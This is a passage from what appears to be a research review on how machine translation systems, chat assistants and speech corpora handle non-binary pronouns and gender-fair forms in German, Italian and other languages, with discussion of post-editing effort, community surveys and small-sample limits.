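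### Rare forms

The best direct evidence that the rarity of these forms in training data affects translation comes from Tower, whose developers published the data from the last stage of its training. Piergentili and colleagues searched this data and found *ə* three times, always in English text, and no *ɜ* or asterisks. That fits Tower's failure to use the new endings when given no examples. The developers of the other models had not released comparable data, so outside researchers could not check whether GPT-4 did better because its training data contained more of these forms.

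But rarity doesn't make the forms impossible to learn. Saunders and colleagues invented the Spanish placeholder, and their system still learned to choose it correctly more than half the time. The German models reused *xier* after it had appeared once. Rarity explains why systems don't use new forms by default better than it explains why they misuse them after clear instructions.

### Words split into fragments

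Language models don't read whole words. Most of them use a fixed list of fragments, which developers often build with a method called byte pair encoding. The method starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often in a large text:

1. If *t* and *r* are often neighbours, *tr* joins the list.
2. If *tr* often comes before *o*, *tro* joins the list.
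3. After tens of thousands of merges, common words are single fragments and rare words are still in pieces.

A model might therefore process *maestro* as one fragment but *maestrə* as *ma*, *estr* and *ə*. Much of what it has learned about teachers is associated with the fragment *maestro* and may not carry over to the three pieces. Piergentili and colleagues cite Ovalle and colleagues (2023), who identified this splitting as a major cause of language models' trouble with English neopronouns.

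The translation experiments can't confirm this, because none of them changed only the fragments, and their results are mixed. Without examples, GPT-4 and Mixtral did better with the asterisk, an ordinary keyboard character, than with the schwa. But the schwa version also required two different letters, and GPT-4 got its best result with the schwa once it had eight examples. In German, *en* is a very common letter sequence that probably needs only one fragment, yet the models reused it far less well than *xier*. A common fragment may be a disadvantage, because the model has already learned other uses for it, such as the ending of many German verbs.

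Neo-GATE could help distinguish between these explanations. Some Italians use *-u* as a neutral ending, as in *unu scienziatu* ("a scientist"). This ending is just as new to most models as the schwa but uses an ordinary letter. If models did clearly better with *-u* than with *ə* under the same prompt, unusual characters would be part of the problem. If they did equally badly with both, the main difficulty would be learning where the endings go.

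### Competing sets of forms

Competing forms affect both the systems and their scores. Piergentili and colleagues' simplest prompt named the character to use but didn't explain how to apply it to short words such as articles. Italians have proposed both *lɜ* and *ɜ* for the plural "the". If a model wrote the version missing from the reference, it would get no credit and the word would be counted as an extra mis-generation. Some of the improvement with examples may therefore have come from showing the model which version the test expected.

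French has even more variety. Writers use *enseignant.e*, *enseignant/e*, *enseignant-e* and *enseignantE* for "teacher", and *iel*, *al* and *ul* as pronouns. Jourdan and colleagues provide a dictionary that converts their chosen forms into others, so that testers can accept several answers. Developers could produce training data in a similar way, by writing each sentence once with placeholders and generating a copy for every set of forms, labelled with the name of the set. This would avoid splitting a small amount of data among the competing forms.

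A system may not handle all these forms equally well. *En*, the form recommended by the Verein für geschlechtsneutrales Deutsch, a society for gender-neutral German, scored over 40 percentage points lower than *xier*. A developer who tested only *xier* would miss this problem. None of these experiments tested today's leading models, which may well do much better. Running Neo-GATE's 841 sentences on one of them with several sets of endings would be inexpensive and would show which users still get worse translations because of the form they chose.

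## Commercial translation services and the work of correcting them

Most people who need a translation paste their text into Google Translate, DeepL or a chat assistant, then use the result as it is or have a translator correct it.

### Pronouns in three services, 2023

Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023), in *What about em?*, tested Google Translate, Microsoft's Bing and DeepL on eight sets of English pronouns. These were "he", "she", "they", the neopronouns "xe" and "ey", "vam" (made from a noun, with forms such as "vamp" and "vampself"), an emoji and the number 0. The results don't describe today's services, but they are a good guide to the kinds of mistakes to look for.

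The team put each pronoun into 20 sentence patterns, four for each of its five grammatical forms. Ten patterns came from WinoMT and referred to people by their jobs. The other ten were simpler, such as "Liam received a good grade, so \_\_\_ was happy". With a few extra sentences for "themself", this made 164 sentences, which the services translated into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian. DeepL didn't offer Farsi, so the total was about 2,300 translations. Native speakers judged whether each one was grammatical, whether it kept the meaning, and what had happened to the pronoun.

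Unfamiliar pronouns also made the rest of the sentence worse. Compared with "he" and "she", emoji pronouns caused the largest drops, of 16 percentage points in the share of translations that were grammatical and 13 in the share that kept the meaning of everything but the pronoun. When the pronoun counted as part of the meaning, the largest drop was 47 points. Even with "they", only half of the Italian translations were grammatical.

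The services translated "he", "she" and "they" about 90% of the time. They copied "xe", "ey" and "vam" unchanged in about 58% of cases, the emoji in 68% and the 0 in 74%. Copying isn't always a mistake, since some people want to keep their pronoun in every language. But "so vam was happy" became *und Vam war zufrieden*, with a capital letter that makes the pronoun look like someone's name. These German translations show three other problems:

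| Problem | English | German output | Meaning of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misgendering | gave them flowers | schenkte ihm Blumen | gave him flowers |
| Changed meaning | Olivia found eir ring | Olivia fand einen Eir-Ring | Olivia found an "Eir ring" |
| Mistranslated pronoun | to steal eirs | um Eurren zu stehlen | to steal "Eurren" (not a word) |

When the services translated "xe" or "ey", they chose a masculine or feminine pronoun 56% of the time. For the emoji, 50% of the chosen pronouns were masculine and 23% feminine. Results were better for "they", with 65% neutral, but that figure covers only translations with an existing singular pronoun, so it leaves out every sentence in which "they" became a plural.

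A smaller test covered translation from Danish into English, which has a readily available neutral pronoun. The three services translated the Danish neutral pronoun *hen* as "he" in about 72% of cases and never as "they". The test included only 16 sentences with *hen*, but the complete absence of "they" is unlikely to be due to chance.

Lauscher and colleagues used Google Translate through Google Sheets and noticed that the website gave different translations. Test results for one version of a service may therefore not apply to another, even on the same day.

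### How people wanted their pronouns translated

The same team asked people how a translation should treat their own or their friends' pronouns. After a pilot with 149 participants, 44 people took part in the main survey in summer 2022 (the paper's introduction gives 49). They could choose one or more of four policies:

- avoid pronouns;
- copy the original pronoun;
- translate it into a pronoun with a matching identity;
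- list several pronouns.

The third was the most popular, but there was no consensus, and many participants also favoured solutions that avoid gender.

German speakers' own translations were just as varied. For "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy", they repeated Liam's name, left out the second subject or wrote *die Person* ("the person"), none of which needs a new word, or they used the neopronoun *dey*.

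Some survey participants used "they" in English but gave only a gendered pronoun, such as *er* ("he"), for their native language. A service therefore can't infer someone's German pronoun from their English one, even with a perfect dictionary of neopronouns. Lauscher and colleagues recommend letting users choose how pronouns are handled where possible, and otherwise using wording that is unlikely to misgender anyone. The team recruited through groups such as Queer in AI and Transgender Network Switzerland, so the survey is better evidence that preferences differ than of how common each preference is.

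### Conventional services in 2025 and 2026

Singular "they" still comes out as a plural. In EAMT's 2026 workshop proceedings, Joke Daems, Cynthia Van Hee and Alicia Van Muylem report on Dutch subtitles for Cal, a non-binary character in the series *Sex Education*. In April 2025 they ran the English lines through ModernMT, another commercial service. It translated all 19 cases of "they" as a subject with the plural *ze* or *zij* and a plural verb. Overall, it used *ze* or *zij* for 26 of 36 pronouns, which included "them", "their" and "themself". The human subtitlers had used *die*, *hen* or *hun*, which Dutch speakers also use for non-binary people, for 29 of the 36. ModernMT wrote *hen* for "them" three times, but this was probably luck, because *hen* is also the ordinary plural. Viewers who compared the translation strategies found ModernMT's pronouns the least suitable.

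Gender-fair forms in the source text don't help much either. In *Lost in translation?*, Link (2025) gave six systems 24 German sentences in which a teacher explains a topic to a student. The nouns were neutral (*Lehrkraft*), named both men and women (*Lehrer und Lehrerin*, *LehrerIn*), or had a star or colon (*Lehrer\*in*, *Lehrer:in*). The table shows how many Italian translations conveyed the original choice of gender form.

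| System | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Copilot | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemini | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| DeepL | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Google Translate | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Bing | 0 | 4 | 20 |

The three conventional services treated all the forms alike and always translated the student as masculine. Their four partial successes came from *l'insegnante* ("the teacher"), which happens not to show gender. When Link typed a star or colon, Google Translate often displayed "Did you mean Lehrerinnen?" (female teachers).

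Scores for translation into English were lower. The conventional services had no full successes, and no assistant had more than eight. But Link counted "The teacher explains the topic to the student" as a failure because it doesn't reflect the German writer's choice. That sentence misgenders nobody, so the English scores measure lost emphasis more than harm.

*Presenting ENBYS The Europarl Non-BinarY Sentences*, a thesis, covers English, French and Polish, which has a neuter gender. In its tests, DeepL, Google Translate and Microsoft Translator mostly got the general meaning right in each translation direction, but used masculine or feminine forms where the sentence called for non-binary ones.

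### Chat assistants

The assistants led in Link's test, but their lead is weak evidence of how well they handle non-binary forms. Only eight of the 24 sentences had a star or colon, so ChatGPT could have scored 15 without getting any of those eight right. In Italian, the assistants rarely used special characters, and when they did, they used them only in the articles.

Link then explicitly asked the chatbots to include non-binary people. Gemini offered neutral sentences such as *Chi insegna spiega l'argomento a chi studia* ("Whoever teaches explains the topic to whoever studies"). ChatGPT wrote *La:il docente spiega l'argomento alla:allo studentə*, which has a schwa at the end of the word for "student" but pairs feminine and masculine articles. Copilot wrote the masculine *allo studente* and incorrectly described it as gender-neutral, which a user who doesn't know Italian could easily believe.

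Manuel Lardelli's experiment in the EAMT proceedings tested conventional translation services and AI assistants on *Schwindel*, a German novel whose non-binary character, Delia, uses the pronoun *dey*. Between November 2025 and March 2026, 12 translation students in Padua translated one passage with a conventional service (ten chose DeepL) and another with an assistant, usually ChatGPT.

The conventional services used masculine or feminine forms for more than 80% of the words that needed a gender-fair form, and the assistants did so for about half. These figures exclude subject pronouns, which Italian can drop, and possessives, which in Italian don't show the owner's gender. The comparison is rough because the passages differed and 11 of the 12 students had asked their assistant for inclusive or neutral language. The other student, who asked only for a translation, got gendered forms almost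 throughout.

The assistants never used masculine forms for Delia. Lardelli suspects that this was because of the female names and a kiss between Delia and a woman called Ava. They did worst on object pronouns, making 50 of 80 feminine. ChatGPT, for example, translated the kiss as *la baciò* ("kissed her"), although the German pronoun is *demm*. The assistants used the schwa or asterisk for about 14% of the words and sometimes got the form wrong, as in *fumator\*a* ("smoker"), where the feminine ending remains after the asterisk.

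Students used ChatGPT-4o and other assistants of the time, and newer models may follow such instructions better. The results for DeepL are more worrying for ordinary users, because it gave the students no way to specify Delia's gender.

### From two options to three

Several companies have introduced features for choosing between masculine and feminine translations. Microsoft has gone furthest towards adding a neutral option, but only for programmers who build its Azure Translator into their own software. It announced a preview that let them request a male, female or neutral translation, and released the finished version in June (Microsoft, 2026). The sample code requests a feminine Spanish translation of a sentence that refers to a doctor as "she".

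According to Microsoft's documentation, the setting works only when a language model translates the text. If the programmer leaves it blank and the original is gender-neutral, Microsoft says to expect a neutral translation, or a random gender if the target language has no neutral term.

The neutral setting doesn't let users request *xier* or the schwa. Programmers can attach up to five sample translations to influence the style. Samples containing the schwa might lead the service to use it, since examples greatly improved GPT-4's use of new Italian endings, but this would need testing. People using the public Bing page can't attach samples.

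DeepL's Clarify feature, launched in March 2025, instead asks users about unclear passages, including references to gender, according to The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025). According to DeepL's *Clarify* page, it works between English and German. In an account of the feature's development, DeepL staff recall that users had often raised gender, for instance in translations of "doctor".

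Asking the user about gender is sensible, because the user often knows the answer and the software can't determine it. But the question helps a non-binary person only if one of the possible answers suits them, and there is no good evidence yet that the public versions of Clarify or Google Translate offer more than masculine and feminine. Google announced masculine and feminine versions for words of unclear gender, but Link never saw them, so even a choice between those two isn't reliable in Google Translate.

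### What correction costs

Post-editing means correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. For *Gender-Fair Post-Editing*, Lardelli and Gromann (2023) asked six professional translators to post-edit three German translations that DeepL had produced in July 2022. Each English source text was about 150 words long and described non-binary actors and characters in a television series. The translators had to correct DeepL's mistakes in 26 of the 31 phrases that involved gender.

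They used neutral rewording for the first text, gender-inclusive characters such as the star for the second, and a neosystem for the third. A neosystem is a full set of new articles, pronouns and endings. In the Sylvain system, which four of the six chose, "a Muslim actor" is *einin muslimischin Schauspielernin*.

| Approach | Average time | Time per word | Translators' view | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
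| Neutral rewording | 19 min 59 s | 7.9 s | workable, but needs creativity | one misgendering, one generic masculine |
| Inclusive characters | 17 min 49 s | 7.0 s | easiest, according to four | no misgendering, two generic masculines |
| Neosystem | 24 min 4 s | 9.0 s | hardest, according to four | six misgenderings, mistakes in 35% of segments |

Individual words caused much of the difficulty. Translators found no neutral German word for a school student. The gender star is hard to insert into the German word for "doctor", because the feminine *Ärztin* has an umlaut that the masculine *Arzt* lacks. All six misgenderings in the third text involved "nanny", whose usual German translation, *Kindermädchen*, contains the word for "girl".

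With the neosystem, translators had to look up forms throughout. One said they had little attention left for the rest of the translation. Another gave *Kinder* ("children") a new article, although the plural was already neutral. Only one of the six translators produced a text without errors, using a simpler system with the ending *-ens*.

The translators had never used neosystems at work, so these mistakes may be due more to unfamiliarity than to the neosystems themselves. In the abstract of a talk in the EAMT proceedings, Sofie Decock reports that targeted training in non-binary language made interpreters more fluent and accurate. Interpreters have less time to think than translators do, so similar training might well help with post-editing.

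### What six or twelve translators can show

Lardelli and Gromann found no statistically significant difference in time between the approaches. All six translators were slower with the neosystem than with inclusive characters, but the gap ranged from 8 seconds to nearly 16 minutes. Calculating a 95% confidence interval from the six gaps gives:

average gap = 6 min 15 s
standard error = 6 min 43 s / √6 ≈ 2 min 45 s
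interval = 6 min 15 s ± 2.57 × 2 min 45 s ≈ −1 min to +13 min

The neosystem could therefore add almost nothing to the time or increase it by three-quarters. The cause is also uncertain, because translators always used the neosystem last and with the same text. They might have slowed down because they were tired, or practice on the first two texts might have made them faster and hidden some of the time the neosystem added.

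The study also does not show how much time gender-fair language adds to an ordinary job, because nobody post-edited a comparable text without it. Translators spent some of the 18 to 24 minutes on style. In interviews, they said that deciding how far to adapt the machine translation was harder than dealing with gender.

*Faster, but not less demanding* (Lardelli, 2025) compared post-editing with translating from scratch. Twelve language professionals either post-edited or translated three English texts about non-binary actors, using a different approach for each text. Post-editing was usually faster, but both tasks felt demanding. Lardelli's book *Gender-fair language in translation and post-editing* (2025), based on the same design, reports that neosystems increased on-screen activity and perceived effort, and that translators used them less successfully.

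A biased machine translation can still save time, even when most of its references to people are wrong. This is useful both for everyday work and for building test data, and Lardelli and Gromann suggest post-editing as a quicker way to produce gender-fair reference translations.

The size of the saving is much less certain. If each group had six people and their times had the 6-minute spread that the 2023 study found for neutral rewording, a comparison on one text could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 10 minutes, half the time the task took. The two studies are also so similar that they may have used the same six post-editors, in which case the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

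If several professionals struggle with the same word, even a small sample shows that the word is a real obstacle, and if one of them finishes an error-free text with a neosystem, it shows that the task is possible. Percentages such as the 35% are less reliable, because they could easily change with another six people. The 2023 group included no non-binary translators, and most already used gender-fair language at work, so translators with less experience might need longer or leave more errors.

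Software could take over some of the repetitive editing. Fairslator, a tool by Michal Měchura, checks a machine translation for ambiguities, asks the user what the original means and rewrites the translation to match. It works from English into German, French, Czech and Irish. In the EAMT proceedings, Měchura describes plans to rebuild it as open-source software at the University of Vienna, with ready-made rewrites that a translator can accept or reject with one click. Other people will be able to add modules for their own languages, so a group that uses a particular neosystem could write its rules once and translators wouldn't each have to look them up.

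## What non-binary people and translators say they want

A translation tool that offers a choice of gender-fair forms has to include the forms people want, but researchers have asked only small groups what those are. Translators tended to want a standard, while non-binary people wanted to choose for themselves the words that describe them and the synthetic voices that some of them speak with.

### A workshop in Vienna

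In autumn 2021, ten researchers in Austria ran a three-day workshop on gender-fair machine translation, with German as the main language. They hoped for ten people from each of three groups, but got ten translators, six machine translation experts and five queer and non-binary people, with some belonging to more than one group. *Es geht um Respekt, nicht um Technologie* (Burtscher, Spiel and colleagues, 2022) and *Participatory Research as a Path to Community-Informed, Gender-Fair Machine Translation* (Gromann, Lardelli and colleagues, 2023) describe the results.

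The participants began with examples of bad translations. In a sentence about an employee who needs training, Google Translate and DeepL had turned "they" into "he". Some examples misgendered real non-binary people, so the organisers warned participants beforehand and let them skip the exercise.

Mixed groups then rewrote German profiles of fictional characters, such as the Little Mermaid, in gender-fair language. Some repeated names instead of using pronouns, and replaced *Meerjungfrau* ("mermaid", literally "sea maiden") with *Meerwesen* ("sea being"). Two groups used a neosystem with forms such as *einey gute Arzte* ("a good doctor"). People who already knew gender-fair language found it easier to write a new text than to convert the old one, because a gendered word like "mermaid" is easy to overlook. Anyone who builds a corpus by converting existing German texts could also overlook such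 words.

When each community met separately to describe its ideal world, the translators and machine translation experts asked for standards with some flexibility. They thought a standard would help clients and readers accept gender-fair language, and would give software regular patterns to learn. The queer and non-binary group asked for respect and "just to be able to exist". They didn't want a single solution, because people's preferences differ and change.

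"One size fails all" became the workshop's slogan, and everyone agreed that the best method is to ask the person concerned. But a translation system often can't ask, and the person may not know what options another language has for their pronoun.

Ten of the 20 people who voted preferred gender-inclusive forms and ten preferred neutral ones. Neither account breaks the vote down by community, and all five queer and non-binary participants could have voted the same way, so the result is weak evidence of what non-binary people prefer.

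The mixed groups also proposed three different strategies for German:

| Proposal | Example | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral ending *-ens* | Lesens (reader) | no special characters, easy to pronounce | resembles the German genitive and has no separate plural |
| Sylvain system | Lesernin (reader) | keeps information and gives direct equivalents | can make a person of unknown gender sound non-binary |
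| Gradual change | first forms that include women, then the star, then neutral forms | lets writers and clients adapt in stages | the star already has other functions in software |

The objection to the Sylvain system also matters for test data. English "they" can refer to a non-binary person or to someone whose gender is unknown, like the employee in the training example. A Sylvain form would suit many non-binary people but could give the employee a gender that isn't in the original.

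Participants also wanted to avoid outing people. Someone who uses *xier* among friends may not want the pronoun to appear in a translated email to their employer. Neutral wording is safer in such cases. Burtscher and colleagues also report that queer and non-binary people considered many references to gender unnecessary. Gromann and colleagues conclude that users should be able to choose a strategy for each text, and that software should suggest one where it can.

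### Translators' ratings of German forms

In *Gender-Fair Language in Translation*, Balducci Paolucci, Lardelli and Gromann (2023) asked ten language professionals, nine women and one man, to compare four German versions of four English texts. All ten were native German speakers with translation experience. For each text, they chose the best version and scored it from 0 to 4, then chose the worst and scored it from 0 to −4.

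One text was an interview about Jim, a non-binary pirate in a television series. The table shows how each version translated "pirate" and "their family", along with the results for all four texts.

| Version | "Pirate" | "Their family" | Times best | Times worst | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon with *si:er* | Pira:tin | siese Familie | 20 | 0 | +41 |
| Colon with *xier* | Pira:tin | xiese Familie | 14 | 1 | +32 |
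| *ens* | Piratens | ens Familie | 5 | 11 | −16 |
| Sylvain | Piratnin | nimse Familie | 1 | 28 | −57 |

Balducci Paolucci and colleagues rank the colon with *xier* first because its average score was 2.13, compared with 2.05 for *si:er*. But these averages count only the times someone picked a version as best or worst. Participants chose *si:er* as best more often and gave it more points overall. The two versions are also very similar, and in the sentence about Jim they differ by a single letter.

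The preferred form varied a little between texts. The version with *si:er* scored highest for the pirate interview, a report on Demi Lovato and instructions on supporting a non-binary friend. The version with *xier* scored highest for an interview on Brown University's website. The Sylvain version scored lowest for all four texts. The *ens* version's score ranged from −10 points for the Lovato report to +1 for the instructions. One participant chose the *ens* version as best for all four texts and thought it imitated English "they", while another thought it looked like Dutch.

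These differences may not be due to the type of text, since participants also got used to the forms as they went along. One rated the readability of their preferred version 1 out of 5 for the first text and 3 for the last two.

Even the participants who chose the winning versions rated their readability only about 3 out of 5 on average, and one participant never gave any version more than zero points. No version in the survey used only existing German words, although some participants suggested repeating names or rewording nouns.

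Translators may also judge forms differently when they have to write them. In the post-editing experiment, one task required a neosystem, and four of the six translators chose Sylvain. Balducci Paolucci and colleagues suggest that training could change people's preferences, and say that participants in the Vienna workshop chose *ens* after a thorough introduction. But Gromann and colleagues report that only one of the three groups chose it.

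### What journalists did with Demi Lovato's pronoun

The survey measured translators' preferences among four forms, but journalists writing about Demi Lovato could use any form. Lardelli and Gromann studied 41 German and 48 Italian articles about Lovato, who had announced in an English tweet that they were non-binary and used "they". Eight of the German articles and half of the Italian ones misgendered Lovato throughout. The table shows how journalists dealt with the pronoun; some used more than one method.

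| Treatment of "they" | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Lovato's name | 38.9% | 25.0% |
| Kept the English word | 27.8% | 37.5% |
| Kept the English word and explained it | 22.2% | – |
| Used the plural (*sie*, *loro*) | 6.9% | 29.2% |
| Used the plural and explained it | – | 5.6% |
| Used "he" and "she" together | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Used the neopronoun *xier* | 1.4% | – |
| Did not mention the pronoun | – | 1.4% |

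Lardelli and Gromann mention an Italian comedian who ridiculed Lovato's pronoun solely because of the literal plural translation.

For nouns, journalists mostly used existing words. In German, 68% of the solutions were neutral nouns and 16% had a gender star. In Italian, 72% were neutral nouns or nouns with the same form for men and women, while 21% had an asterisk and 7% a schwa. Fifteen Italian articles translated "proud" from Lovato's tweet, an adjective that normally needs a masculine or feminine ending in Italian. Seven used an adverb instead, six an asterisk and two a schwa.

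When journalists avoided misgendering Lovato, they usually did it with names and neutral words, perhaps because these were the methods they knew or their editors allowed. The study is good evidence of what readers were likely to see in the press, but it doesn't show what non-binary people wanted to read.

### What people want from a synthetic voice

Rincón, Keyes and Cath (2021), in *Speaking from Experience*, interviewed trans and non-binary people who used voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers find conventional voice AI overlooks trans and nonbinary users*, they recruited 15 people through LGBTQ+ community centres and Facebook groups in two cities. Thirteen were negative about how well the assistants' voices represented them, and 11 said the assistants were not designed for people like them.

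The participants objected to adding a single fixed non-binary voice. They thought it would reduce a diverse community to one sound and reinforce the idea that each gender has its own vocal range. They suggested a wide range of voices without gender labels instead.

Better voices would not have resolved participants' worries about privacy and safety, and some participants doubted that developers would keep their promises. Rincón and colleagues recommend designing voice assistants together with trans people and accounting for their particular privacy needs.

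People who speak through a device depend much more on its voice. For *Lived Experiences of Power and Agency*, Hope, Francis and colleagues (2026) surveyed three non-binary adults who use speech-generating devices, which read out typed messages or selected symbols. The participants came from a mailing list of non-binary device users who had agreed to hear about research. Each answered the same open questions twice, a week apart, so that they could add things they noticed in daily life.

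Participants wanted more neutral and queer voices, including one that people couldn't immediately identify as male or female. One answer was "Make it gender weird." Another participant, or perhaps the same one, wanted a deliberately uncanny voice, which developers would normally treat as a fault. The answers also included requests for an Appalachian accent and a gender-neutral New England voice.

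The participants also wanted a lot of control over their voices. "Its my voice and i want the power", one participant wrote. One asked for several voices to switch between "moment to moment". Another used a standard male voice at a lower pitch, but had used a voice that suited them less before their app let them change the pitch. One had chosen a voice because people could understand it, not because it expressed their identity.

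*Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey of 53 device users in eight countries, found a similar problem. Non-binary and transgender respondents, and those born outside the United States, consistently gave their current voices lower ratings for how well they matched their identity. Weinberg, who uses a device himself, reports that he had carefully adjusted an AI voice to sound Argentine, but after the company updated its model, the accent sometimes changed in the middle of a sentence.

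### What this means for a corpus

A translation corpus needs several accepted versions of a sentence about a non-binary person. These should include neutral wording and more than one set of new forms, with each version that uses new forms labelled by the name of the set. The corpus should also record whether "they" refers to a non-binary person, someone of unknown gender or several people.

A corpus can have strict rules for how to write *ens* or Sylvain forms without making everyone use the same system. Such rules would give translators and developers some of the regularity they asked for. The machine translation experts in Vienna saw the lack of example texts as the main obstacle and suggested using rules to generate more.

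User control requires knowing what each person wants. Some people in Lauscher and colleagues' survey used "they" in English but a gendered pronoun in their native language, so a corpus should record preferred forms separately for each language. It should also let people change their preferred forms or choose different ones for different situations.

People need to be able to give more than one answer when asked their gender. All three participants in Hope and colleagues' survey selected "nonbinary" and "genderqueer", and one also selected "man". Two added their own descriptions, "transmasc" and "neuroqueer". A single-choice form like Common Voice's would have lost most of this information. Researchers can still group the answers for a particular analysis, as long as they keep the originals.

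Listeners' labels can't replace self-description, even when the listeners are non-binary themselves. In *Queer, Nonbinary, or Ambiguous?* (De Cet, Hope and Torre, 2026), 18 non-binary speakers of American English described four synthetic voices without knowing that the voices were based on non-binary speakers. Of their 72 descriptions, 39 included terms outside the male–female binary. The most common labels were "nonbinary" (9) and "any gender" (7). De Cet and colleagues take this as a sign that non-binary people often prefer these two labels for such voices, but the task was to describe the voices, not to choose preferred labels. The other 33 descriptions included no term outside the binary, so if these listeners had labelled a corpus, many of its non-binary voices would have ended up under other labels.

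Speakers also need a way to contribute without a gender label. A "prefer not to say" option would separate people who decline to give their gender from those who skipped the question. Researchers can train systems on recordings without a gender label but can't use them to calculate an error rate for non-binary speakers. Some people might agree to a label if only approved researchers could see it, so corpus creators could ask for separate permission to use the recording and the label.

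A speech corpus also needs non-binary people with different accents, and ideally several recordings from those who use more than one voice. Hope and colleagues note that MAGES, one of the few collections suitable for building non-binary voices, has little dialect variety because its speakers come from the Mid-Atlantic region of the United States. Averaging the speakers' voices would produce a single "non-binary voice", which the people interviewed by Rincón and colleagues rejected.

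### How far these volunteers can speak for others

| Study | Participants | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Burtscher and colleagues | 21, including 5 in the queer and non-binary group | activist groups, open calls, personal contacts |
| Balducci Paolucci and colleagues | 10 language professionals, none non-binary | selected for language skills and translation experience |
| Rincón and colleagues | 15 trans or non-binary people | community centres and Facebook groups |
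| De Cet and colleagues | 18 non-binary people | paid participants from Prolific |
| Hope and colleagues | 3 non-binary device users | research mailing list |

Groups this small can easily miss a common need. If 10% of non-binary people want a particular form, the chance that nobody in a random sample wants it is 0.9³ ≈ 73% for three people and 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 21% for 15. Percentages from such small groups are also uncertain. Even if Rincón and colleagues had chosen their 15 participants at random, 13 negative answers would be compatible with a true share of about 60% to 98%.

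None of these samples was random. Community networks mainly reach people who are out to at least some others and have probably thought about gender and language more than most. People who aren't out may care less about neopronouns and more about privacy. Burtscher and colleagues don't know why so few non-binary people came to Vienna. They suggest that the reason may be money, a lack of trust, or fear of being there only as a token. Those who came had to explain repeatedly why they deserved respectful language, and others may have stayed away to avoid this.

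Everyone at the Vienna workshop was white, and most lived in Austria. Burtscher and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to how majority societies in Central Europe understand gender. Twelve of the 18 people in De Cet and colleagues' survey were white, and all spoke American English. Weinberg and colleagues had participants in eight countries but also decline to generalise across cultures.

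Preferences can be quite different in other languages. Lardelli and Gromann cite Marijana Šincek's interviews with three non-binary Croatian speakers, who often used the gendered forms that matched their sex assigned at birth, switched between forms or used neutral wording. They also used the masculine plural pronoun as an equivalent of singular "they". In French, translating "they" this way would usually count as a mistake, so developers can't apply the same rules to every language.

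Small studies can still show that a need exists. If one person wants an Appalachian accent, a corpus of Mid-Atlantic voices doesn't suit everyone. But choosing a default form or voice requires knowing what most people want, and for that researchers need larger and more varied samples in each language. Gromann and colleagues suggest a shorter online version of their workshop, which might also reach people who can't take three days off work.

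## How the existing resources were built and what stood in the way

Researchers who want to test software on non-binary voices have very few recordings to choose from. When Francis and colleagues looked for recordings for their voice-cloning experiment, they found two collections with openly queer speakers. One had only the three voice teachers from the speaker verification study, so they used the other, MAGES, a corpus of 14 speakers. Test sentences with non-binary forms are easier to obtain, because a linguist can write them without recruiting anyone.

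### Three collections of recordings

MAGES (Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech) seems to have grown out of doctoral research at the University of Delaware. Hope (2024), in *Creation, Perception, and Use of Gender Expansive Synthetic Voices*, recruited 16 gender-expansive people online and by word of mouth, and was also one of the speakers. Each person first recorded ten test sentences on their own equipment to catch background noise or stilted reading early. They then read 400 sentences that cover the most common sound sequences in English. Each speaker therefore recorded about as many sentences as all 17 non-binary English speakers in Common Voice 25.0 combined.

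The Palette of Transmasculine Voices is meant for voice therapy, where clients can listen for ways of speaking they might like to adopt. For his master's thesis, *Project POV*, Dolquist (2023) recorded 20 men and transmasculine people who had grown up in or around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. He advertised among people he knew and in two private Facebook groups, one with about 1,500 members and one with 185. Of the 47 people who replied, 31 were eligible and 20 came to a soundproof booth to read 33 sentences. Each received $50 in cash. Some of the speakers were cisgender men, and seven described themselves as non-binary.

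The Transmasculine Attitudes and Speech Corpus (TMASC) also began as a master's project. Wong collected the data between July and October 2017 and published a description of it, *TMASC*, nearly nine years later (Wong, 2026). The corpus has questionnaires from 196 transmasculine people but recordings from only 66 (50 in English and 16 in German). Recording was optional, and some people may have lacked a quiet room, disliked their voice or not wanted to share it. Those who did record used a phone or computer to capture themselves coughing, clearing their throat and reading a short fable.

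| | MAGES | Palette | TMASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers recorded | 14 | 20 | 66 |
| Non-binary speakers | 14 | 7 | some, no count |
| Recruitment | word of mouth, social media | Facebook groups, personal contacts | email, social media |
| Gender question | own words | own words | own words |
| Ethics review | yes | yes | yes |
| Access | after a meeting with the creator | open | registration and password |
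| Main purpose | speech science | voice therapy | research on transmasculine voices |

TMASC participants often used several words for their gender. Among the common ones were "non-binary", "genderqueer" and "agender", but also "male" and "man", so the 66 recordings can't be treated as a non-binary sample. The corpus also excludes, by design, non-binary people who don't consider themselves transmasculine.

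Sheppard and colleagues compare MAGES and the Palette with six general speech corpora and describe four tensions between the customs of AI data collection and the needs of queer communities. They worked from published descriptions and earlier research, and they recommend that future researchers ask queer speakers directly. Their audit did not include TMASC, which makes it a useful extra case.

### Scale and inclusion

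Sheppard and colleagues suggest that a large open call like Common Voice's can miss queer speakers because openly identifying as queer can expose them to discrimination and surveillance. They think smaller, community-focused collections may work better.

TMASC suggests that online collection can work when participants have a reason to describe their gender. Like Common Voice, it let people take part from home on their own devices, and it reached 196 transmasculine people in about three months. Wong had consulted community members, and the questions covered things that mattered to participants, such as whether they were satisfied with their voice. Volunteers who read unrelated sentences aloud for Common Voice have much less reason to describe their gender.

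The community collections are far too small for most comparisons. Even if every TMASC speaker were non-binary, the three collections together would have only 87 non-binary speakers, and detecting a two-point gap in word error rate takes about 126 under fairly favourable assumptions. Researchers also couldn't simply pool the recordings, because the speakers read different texts, in two languages, and used equipment ranging from laptop microphones to studio equipment.

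### Efficiency and engagement

Building trust with a community takes longer than crowdsourcing. Sheppard and colleagues think the small size of MAGES and the Palette reflects the patience this requires. They also value ethics review, which requires researchers to set out in advance how they will recruit people, what the risks are and how they will reduce them.

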